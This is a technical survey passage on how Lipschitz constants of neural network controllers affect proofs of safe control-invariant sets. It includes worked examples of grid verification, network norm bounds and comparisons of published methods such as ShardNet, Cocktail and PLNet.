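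If a vehicle cannot stop, requiring a Lipschitz controller can leave it with no invariant set at all. Consider a robot that drives at constant speed in a round, empty room and can turn instantly. Some controller can keep it in the room from every position, for example by heading outwards from the center and then bending into a circle, so the maximal control-invariant set is the whole room. That policy is discontinuous at the center, where there is no preferred direction. No Lipschitz policy that depends only on position can keep the robot in the room from any starting point. By the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem, a trajectory that stayed in the room forever would have to approach a resting point or a closed orbit, and a closed orbit in the plane always encloses a resting point. This robot never rests, so the true safe region of every such policy is empty. If a pillar stands in the middle of the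 room, a continuous policy can keep the robot in the room by circling the pillar. *Necessary conditions for feedback stabilization and safety* (2021) gives general topological conditions of this kind for both safety and convergence.

A policy with memory can avoid the obstruction. The controller in *Obstacle Avoidance via Hybrid Feedback* (2021) switches between one mode that drives the robot toward the goal and another that steers it around an obstacle. The thresholds for entering and leaving the avoidance mode differ, so small errors can't make the robot switch back and forth. The robot reaches the goal from every starting position and avoids the obstacles. A neural policy that receives the current mode as an extra input could do the same.

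### Sets that a continuous policy can hold

In the common case where the plant is linear, the input limits are convex, and the maximal control-invariant set is a convex polytope, a continuous policy can always keep the state inside that set. Each corner of the polytope has an admissible input that keeps the next state in the set. The policy applies these inputs at the corners and interpolates them linearly within triangles that divide the polytope, or their equivalents in higher dimensions. Because the plant is linear, the next state from a weighted average of corners is the same weighted average of the corners' next states, which lies in the set because the set is convex. This policy is continuous and piecewise affine (linear plus a constant on each piece), so a ReLU network can represent it exactly.

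The construction fails if the set isn't convex, because a mixture of two safe successors may lie outside the set, but a continuous policy may still exist. Chung and Kousik (2025), in *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis*, train an ordinary ReLU controller until a mixed-integer program proves that it keeps an affine plant in a non-convex set.

*ShardNet* (Chung and Kousik, 2026) lets the policy jump instead. It represents the safe set as a union of polyhedra. At each state, a classifier picks one polyhedron of safe inputs, and a projection moves the network's proposed input to the nearest point in it. The choice can change abruptly between states, but the output is safe even if the classifier is badly trained. Chung and Kousik tested both approaches on a double integrator with a safe set made of two polyhedra, where the policy also had to stay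 close to a given linear controller. An ordinary network matched the controller with a mean squared error of 0.000008 but often left the set. Retraining it with the earlier method made it safe but raised the error to 0.8, while ShardNet was safe with an error of 0.3. The comparison doesn't show how much of ShardNet's advantage comes from allowing jumps and how much from an easier training problem.

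Value functions can jump even when the policy is smooth. In the scalar example with k = 2 and the constraint |x| ≤ 2, the largest value of h = |x| − 2 along a trajectory is |x| − 2 for every start in [−1, 1], but infinite for a start just outside, because the state grows without limit. A continuous network can't match this value function near the edge of the safe region, but the continuous function |x| − 1 still certifies the whole region. A network trained to certify a set can therefore do better than one trained only to imitate the exact value function.

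Chung and Kousik also trained a ReLU value function with 64 hidden neurons to certify a control-invariant set for a double integrator. An earlier method treated every state it couldn't verify as a violation, so retraining shrank the set unnecessarily. Chung and Kousik used a mixed-integer program to check whether each suspected violation was real and retrained the value function only on the real ones. Their certified set was three times as large as the earlier method's, and the repair took 113 iterations instead of 444.

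## Do smaller Lipschitz constants make invariant sets easier to prove?

Smaller Lipschitz constants usually make invariant sets easier to prove, because a verifier can check the closed loop with fewer, larger cells. This reduction in cells multiplies with every state variable. But a policy that is too flat barely keeps the state inside the set, and the verifier then needs small cells to prove a condition that holds by only a small margin.

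### Counting the cells of a grid proof

The simplest Lipschitz proof checks the decrease condition at the center of every cell in a grid and extends each result to the rest of the cell. Let F(x) = f(x, π(x)) be the closed loop, let D(x) = V(F(x)) − V(x) be the change in V over one step, and let L_V and L_F be the Lipschitz constants of V and F.

If x moves by a distance r, F(x) moves by at most L_F·r, so V(F(x)) changes by at most L_V·L_F·r. V(x) itself changes by at most L_V·r. D therefore changes by at most L_V(L_F + 1)r. If V falls by at least m at the center of a cell, it can't rise anywhere in the cell as long as the cell's radius satisfies

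r ≤ m / (L_V(L_F + 1)).

A slightly smaller radius gives a strict decrease. The policy affects the result through L_F. If the next state changes by at most L_x per unit of state and L_u per unit of input, then

L_F ≤ L_x + L_u·L_π,

where L_π is the policy's Lipschitz constant.

Suppose m = 0.1, L_V = 1, L_x = 1 and L_u = 0.5, and the grid covers the box [−1, 1]ⁿ. If distance is the largest difference in any coordinate, a cell of radius r is a cube with side 2r.

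| L_π | Bound on L_F | Cell radius | Cells per axis | Cells, 2 states | Cells, 4 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.033 | 30 | 900 | 810,000 |
| 20 | 11 | 0.0083 | 120 | 14,400 | about 207 million |

A policy ten times as steep needs four times as many cells per axis, which multiplies the total by 16 with two states, by 256 with four and by about 17 million with twelve. The factor per axis is four rather than ten because the plant and V also contribute to the slope of D. Their contribution also limits how much smoothing the policy can reduce the number of cells. Even a constant policy would need 20 cells per axis, or 400 in total with two states.

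The choice of norm also affects how many cells the proof needs. If the constants refer to Euclidean distance, the corner of a four-dimensional cube is twice as far from its center as the middle of a face, so the cells must be half as wide and the proof needs 16 times as many.

Rescaling V, by contrast, doesn't change the cell radius, because dividing V by ten, for example, divides both L_V and m by ten. A designer can therefore cap L_V at any value without losing anything, but the cap won't speed up the proof.

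With a fixed number of cells, a larger Lipschitz constant L_π for the policy makes the certified set smaller. On the grid with 120 cells per axis, V has to fall by at least 0.025 at every cell center if L_π is 2, and by at least 0.1 if L_π is 20. The proof fails wherever V falls by less, so the threshold has to exclude those states even if the policy handles them safely.

### Too flat is as bad as too steep

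The smallest possible L_π may not be the best choice in the formula, because the margin m also depends on the policy. We can calculate this effect exactly for the earlier scalar plant, x⁺ = 2x + u with u = −sat(kx). Let the candidate set be [−0.7, 0.7], which is invariant for gains k from 1 to about 6.6.

Suppose a verifier bounds the plant and the policy separately. On a cell from a to b, with a ≥ 0, the next state lies between 2a − sat(kb) and 2b − sat(ka). The proof succeeds if this range lies within [−0.7, 0.7] for every cell. The table shows the smallest number of equal cells needed on each side of 0 for the proof to succeed. It also shows the number needed if the verifier instead checks cell centers with the single constant L_F ≤ 2 + k.

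| Gain k | Largest next state | Margin to 0.7 | Cells per side, separate bounds on each cell | Cells per side, one constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 11 | 11 |
| 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 8 | 17 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 14 | 58 |

The smoothest policy in the table, with a gain of 1.1, needs more cells than the one with a gain of 5. It moves a state at the edge only from 0.7 to 0.63, and errors in the bounds quickly use up that margin. At a gain of 5, the margin is slightly larger, but the policy changes so fast near 0 that its output range on each cell is wide. The proof is easiest at gains in between, where the policy pulls states well inside the set without a steep slope.

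All five proofs would need only one cell if the verifier analyzed the policy and plant together. A mixed-integer program can encode the clipped policy and this linear plant exactly and compute the largest next state directly. The cell counts therefore depend on the verification method as well as the policy.

Lipschitz bounds are loose here because a Lipschitz constant limits the size of a slope but doesn't include its sign. At a gain of 1.5, the input opposes the state, and the closed loop's slope near 0 is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. The formula instead adds 2 and 1.5 to get 3.5, as it would for the destabilizing policy u = +1.5x. Lowering L_π reduces this error, but it may also reduce the stabilizing effect that the proof depends on.

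### Estimating a network's Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant of a neural policy has to be computed, or at least bounded from above. The standard bound multiplies the spectral norms of the weight matrices, which are the largest factors by which the matrices can stretch a vector. *ReachNN* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2019) gives each layer's factor as the norm of its weight matrix for ReLU and tanh, and a quarter of that norm for sigmoid, whose slope never exceeds ¼.

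The product of the layers' norms overstates the true constant because it is calculated as if every layer stretched by its maximum at the same time. In the two-neuron network for sat(kx), the first weight matrix is the column (k, k), with norm 1.41k, and the second is the row (1, −1), with norm 1.41. The product is 2k, twice the true constant, because the first layer sends every change in x along the direction (1, 1), which the second layer cancels. For k = 5, using the product instead of the true constant raises the number of cells per side from 17 to 35.

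The error can compound with depth. If each of six layers contributed a factor 1.5 times too large, the product would be about 11 times too large.

Local bounds are tighter because a policy is rarely at its steepest everywhere. Huang and colleagues propagate the range of states in a cell through the network and use each layer's input range to tighten that layer's factor in the bound. A sigmoid neuron whose input stays between 2 and 3 has a slope of at most 0.105, less than half the global limit. A ReLU neuron that is off across the whole cell contributes nothing, so the verifier can drop its row of weights.

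Deleting neurons that are off helps in some cells of the clipped policy but not in others. With k = 5, one of the two neurons is off between −0.1 and 0.1, and deleting it gives the exact slope of 5. Between 0.3 and 0.4, both neurons are on and the policy's output is constant, but the product of the norms is still 10. Multiplying the two matrices before taking the norm gives the correct slope, 0.

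Tighter Lipschitz constants can enlarge the certified set as well as shorten the proof. Take the same plant with a gain of 2, V(x) = |x| and cells of radius 0.01. Near the edge of the true safe region, at x = 1, V falls by 1 − x per step. With the global constant, 4 + 1 = 5, V must fall by at least 0.05 at each cell center, so the certified set extends to x = 0.96. For states above 0.5, the policy's output is constant, so the local constant is 3 and the certified set extends to 0.98.

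*Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Schwan, Jones and Kuhn, 2022) points out that a mixed-integer program can compute the exact Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network. This removes the error that comes from multiplying the norms of the layers' weight matrices, but the constant still bounds only the size of a change in the controller's output, not its sign.

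*Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) proves that removing weights from a policy never worsens a global bound built from layer norms, whereas the tighter local bound may rise or fall. The global result depends on the norm used. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries, can only fall when an entry becomes zero, but the spectral norm can rise. For example, replacing the −1 with 0 in the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) raises its spectral norm from 1.41 to 1.62.

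### Why following the loop for many steps is worse

Lipschitz bounds multiply when a proof follows the closed loop through time. Zhang, Ruan and Xu (2023), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems*, prove that if two starting states are a distance d apart, then after one control step of length δ their successors are at most

(L_u·L_π·δ + 1)·e^(L_x·δ)·d

apart. Here the plant runs in continuous time, so L_x and L_u bound how fast its velocity changes with the state and the input. The network holds its output constant during each step. Over many steps, the factors multiply.

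With L_x = 1, L_u = 0.5 and steps of 0.05 seconds, the bound grows by a factor of about 1.10 per step for L_π = 2 and 1.58 for L_π = 20. After 100 steps, it is about 20,000 times its initial value for L_π = 2 and 6 × 10¹⁹ times for L_π = 20, even though the real trajectories may well be converging. An invariance proof uses only one step, so the policy's Lipschitz constant enters only once.

Zhang and colleagues avoid much of this growth by estimating local constants for the whole system from start to finish. Suppose a system output has the values φ₁ and φ₂ at the ends of an interval of initial states with width d, and its Lipschitz constant there is l. The output can't fall below

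(φ₁ + φ₂)/2 − l·d/2

anywhere in between. The program, DeepNNC, repeatedly splits the interval with the lowest bound until that bound is within a chosen tolerance of the smallest value found. A smaller l raises the bound and reduces the number of splits. If l is below the true constant, the result isn't sound, so estimates of l need a guarantee of their own.

The paper reports that the program ran 37 to 768 times as fast as three earlier tools on average. All of these tools compute reachable states over a finite horizon, not invariant sets.

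### Distilling a smoother policy

*Cocktail* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) directly measured how smoothing a policy affects an invariance proof. It starts from two existing controllers per plant and uses reinforcement learning to mix them with weights that depend on the state. This mixture is too complicated to verify, so the method distills it by training a single small network to imitate the mixture.

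Each mixture was distilled in two ways. Direct distillation minimizes only the imitation error. Robust distillation also penalizes the size of the weights and, in some training steps, perturbs the state in the direction that most increases the error. The penalty and the perturbations both push the Lipschitz constant down.

| Plant | States | Lipschitz bound, direct | Lipschitz bound, robust | Safe runs, direct | Safe runs, robust |
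|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator, controlled | 2 | 20.5 | 7.6 | 98.4% | 98.8% |
| Three-state system | 3 | 12.1 | 7.1 | 97.6% | 99.0% |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 126.1 | 72.5 | 99.0% | 98.6% |

On the oscillator, computing an invariant set took about 32 minutes for the smoother network and about 11 hours for the other. The smoother network's certified set was also larger. On the three-state system, the comparison covered only reachable states over 15 steps. The proof for the smoother network finished within minutes, but the program ran out of memory on the other network after 12 steps.

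The method behind these proofs explains the difference. It replaces the network with a Bernstein polynomial, which is built from the network's values at grid points, and treats the remaining error as an extra disturbance. For a network with constant L on a box of width w, with a polynomial of degree d in each of n variables, ReachNN gives the error bound

(L/2)·√(n/d)·w.

On the oscillator's box, which is 4 units wide, a polynomial of degree 3 has an error bound of 33 for the direct network and 12 for the robust one. The controller's output only ranges from −20 to 20, so both bounds are too loose to use unless the box is split. If the Lipschitz constant is 2.7 times as large, keeping the same error requires a degree about seven times as high or, with two states, about seven times as many pieces. The proof actually took about 20 times as long, probably because higher degrees also slow down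 each later step.

Any remaining error acts as a disturbance, and the set must stay invariant despite it, so a larger error shrinks the set. This is why the steeper network's set was smaller even after 11 hours and with higher-degree polynomials.

The smoothing does not appear to have hurt performance, and the robust networks used less control energy on all three plants. Each safety percentage comes from 500 runs, so the 0.4-point differences on the oscillator and cart-pole amount to two runs each and could easily be due to chance. Under attacks that perturb the measured state, the share of safe runs rose from 95.2% to 98.8% on the oscillator and from 92.2% to 96% on the cart-pole.

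The Lipschitz figures are products of layer norms, so they don't measure the networks' true Lipschitz constants. Penalizing the weights automatically reduces the product, but the true constant may have fallen by more or less. The comparison also uses only one pair of networks per plant.

A small Lipschitz constant doesn't make a controller good by itself. One of the original controllers for the three-state system was a polynomial with a constant of 0.72, by far the smallest in the comparison, but it had the lowest share of safe runs, 88.6%.

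### When the proof needs the slope of the imitation error

Networks that imitate a model predictive controller allow a different kind of proof. The original controller's optimal cost J*(x) is already a Lyapunov function, so the proof has to show that the network stays close enough to that controller for J* to keep falling. Schwan and colleagues compare their method with an earlier one based on Lipschitz constants, on a double integrator whose input is limited to 1.

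The earlier method proves that the state converges to a neighborhood of the equilibrium from anywhere in a large sublevel set of J* if the network's output always differs from the original controller's by less than 0.1673. To prove convergence to the equilibrium itself, the method requires this difference to stay below 0.0010 and, near the equilibrium, to have a Lipschitz constant below 0.0436.

Schwan and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on 1,000 samples of the original controller. Networks that were large enough passed the first test, but none passed the second, and the Lipschitz constant of the error was generally orders of magnitude above the limit.

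A network can imitate the original controller accurately and still have an error with a steep slope. If the error rises from 0 to 0.001 over a distance of 0.01, its slope is 0.1, more than twice the limit. Both the network and the original controller are piecewise affine, and their kinks rarely fall in the same places, so their slopes differ on small pieces even where their outputs almost agree. Adding neurons adds kinks, and further training on output values doesn't directly align the slopes.

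The direct method replaces both tests with a mixed-integer program that searches for the state where J*(x⁺) − J*(x) + ε|x|² is largest, for a small positive ε. It accepts the network if that value isn't positive. This proved convergence even for very small networks that failed the weaker Lipschitz test. It failed on a few networks with one hidden layer of 8 to 12 neurons, and Schwan and colleagues attribute those failures to chance in training. The direct method also has to solve a harder optimization problem, with a nonconvex quadratic objective, while the Lipschitz method needs only linear objectives.

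Lipschitz bounds also gave a poor estimate of the region's size. For a network that controls a power converter, Schwan and colleagues needed a ball of states in which the network's first input is compatible with all later constraints. If the constraints on state and input are Dx + Eu ≤ d and the policy satisfies |u| ≤ L|x|, a ball fits if its radius is at most

min over i of dᵢ / (|Dᵢ| + |Eᵢ|·L),

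where Dᵢ and Eᵢ are the rows of the two matrices. Schwan and colleagues call the resulting inner region very conservative. On the scalar plant with a gain of 1.5, where the next state has to stay in [−1, 1], the same formula gives a radius of 1/3.5, or 0.29, although the whole interval is safe. The formula allows for an input that pushes the state outwards, which this policy never produces.

Schwan and colleagues also show a way to avoid slopes altogether. Tube MPC is model predictive control with constraints tightened to withstand disturbances up to a chosen size. They designed a tube controller for the converter that tolerates input errors of up to 0.1, then trained a network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons to imitate it. Using a mixed-integer program, they found that the largest imitation error was 0.073. Because this is within the tolerated limit, the guarantee for the network covers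 every state from which the tube controller works. Near the equilibrium, a linear controller takes over from the network.

This proof covers all of the tube controller's region, but the tightened constraints have already made that region smaller. Schwan and colleagues doubled the prediction horizon from 10 steps to 20 to recover some of the loss.

### Networks with a built-in limit

Training with a penalty lowers the Lipschitz constant by an unpredictable amount. Recent work builds the limit into the network instead. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) uses layers that can't increase distances. One simple way to build such a layer is to divide its weight matrix by its spectral norm at every training step. The paper's network also multiplies its input and output by √γ, so its Lipschitz constant is at most γ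 regardless of training.

They give the policy and the certificate separate limits. The limit on V has little effect because a valid V stays valid after scaling. The limit on the policy does matter, so they suggest a larger γ for the policy to make up for the lost flexibility. They acknowledge that both networks can represent fewer functions than ordinary networks, but accept this because the proofs become much faster.

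The built-in limit also allows more accurate bounds. A plain Lipschitz bound is computed as if D rose at its steepest rate from the center of a cell outwards. Wei and colleagues bound the second and third derivatives of their networks, so the verifier can use the actual slope at the center and needs the worst case only for how fast the slope changes.

A one-dimensional example shows how much larger the cells can be with the refined bound. Let the margin be 0.1, the global Lipschitz constant of D 12, the slope at the center 0.5 and the second derivative at most 12. The plain bound allows a cell of radius 0.1/12, or 0.0083. The refined bound requires 0.5r + 6r² ≤ 0.1, which allows a radius of 0.094, about 11 times as large.

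The refined bounds require V to have three continuous derivatives, because in continuous time the condition already contains the gradient of V and the verifier must differentiate that twice more. ReLU units are therefore unsuitable for V, though the policy may still use them. Wei and colleagues also require V to decrease under a disturbance of limited size. They tested the approach on six plants, including a pendulum, a planar quadrotor and a robot arm.

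How much a Lipschitz limit reduces performance depends on how steep the best policy has to be. *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (2025) analyzes policies that copy recorded expert actions under such a limit. It splits the worst-case loss of reward when an adversary perturbs the measured state into the imitation error, which grows when the limit is too tight to follow the expert, and the effect of the perturbation, which shrinks as the limit tightens. The paper reports that this trade-off does not seem to affect performance much in practice. Its guarantee covers reward but not whether any set is invariant.

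If the plant has random disturbances, a certificate can require V to fall on average. The average of functions with a common Lipschitz constant has at most that constant, so the grid formula and its cell counts still apply, with an extra error for computing the average at each center. If the policy adds Gaussian noise to its actions, *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* bounds the change in the action distribution between two states by a multiple of L_π that shrinks as the noise grows. But unbounded noise also rules out invariance, as it does for the softmax policies in the cruise control task.

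### Limits on the certificate

Ledesma Martin and Pauli varied the limits on the certificate rather than on the policy. Their PLNet certificate is built on a network that stretches distances by a factor between μ and ν. They fixed μ at 0.5, raised ν from 1 to 16, and trained and verified one pair of networks for each value of ν on each plant. The table gives the certified areas before and after they expanded the verified box.

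| ν/μ | Pendulum, first | Pendulum, expanded | Share of the expanded box | Path tracking, first | Path tracking, expanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 262 | 1,511 | 48% | 15.3 | 27.1 |
| 4 | 147 | 558 | 26% | 10.9 | 19.5 |
| 8 | 97 | 494 | 18% | 12.8 | 12.8 |
| 16 | 84 | 464 | 16% | 11.7 | 17.7 |
| 32 | 64 | 232 | 12% | 10.4 | 18.8 |

On the pendulum, the certified area fell by a factor of 6.5 as the ratio grew from 2 to 32, mostly because the shape of the sets changed. The share of the verified box that the set fills fell by a factor of 4, while the box's area fell by a factor of only 1.6, as its bounds narrowed from ±28 to ±22. A large ratio permits long, thin sublevel sets, like the quadratic certificate's ellipse.

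The ratio guarantees much smaller sets than the networks achieved. In the ±12 training box, a ratio of 2 ensures that the set contains a disc of radius 6, with an area of 113. A ratio of 32 ensures only a radius of 0.375, with an area of 0.44, but the trained network's set had an area of 64, so training evidently doesn't shrink the set as far as the ratio allows.

Path tracking shows no steady trend. The smallest ratio again gave the largest set, but the smallest expanded set came from a ratio of 8, where the verifier couldn't add any rings to the box. All ten runs used the same random seed. In Ledesma Martin and Pauli's main experiment, five seeds with a ratio of 4 gave expanded path-tracking areas with a standard deviation of 8.1, so chance could account for most of the differences in the last column. The pendulum result is more reliable at low ratios, where a ratio of 2 gave an area of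 1,511, well above the 1,040 that the best of the five seeds reached with a ratio of 4.

Verification was slow with the tightest Lipschitz limit on the pendulum and with the loosest on path tracking. The pendulum run with the tightest limit needed three rounds of training and verification, while the other four passed on the first attempt. On path tracking, joint training took about 19 times as long with the loosest limit as with the tightest.

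Ledesma Martin and Pauli warn that overly tight limits can prevent training from succeeding. On their pendulum, a ratio of 1 would make success impossible, because V would be a multiple of the squared distance from the equilibrium. In their discrete model, the next angle depends only on the present angle and speed, so a leaning rod at rest has the same angle one step later, whatever torque the motor applies. Its speed can only stay at zero or increase, so the squared distance can't fall and no policy satisfies the decrease condition.
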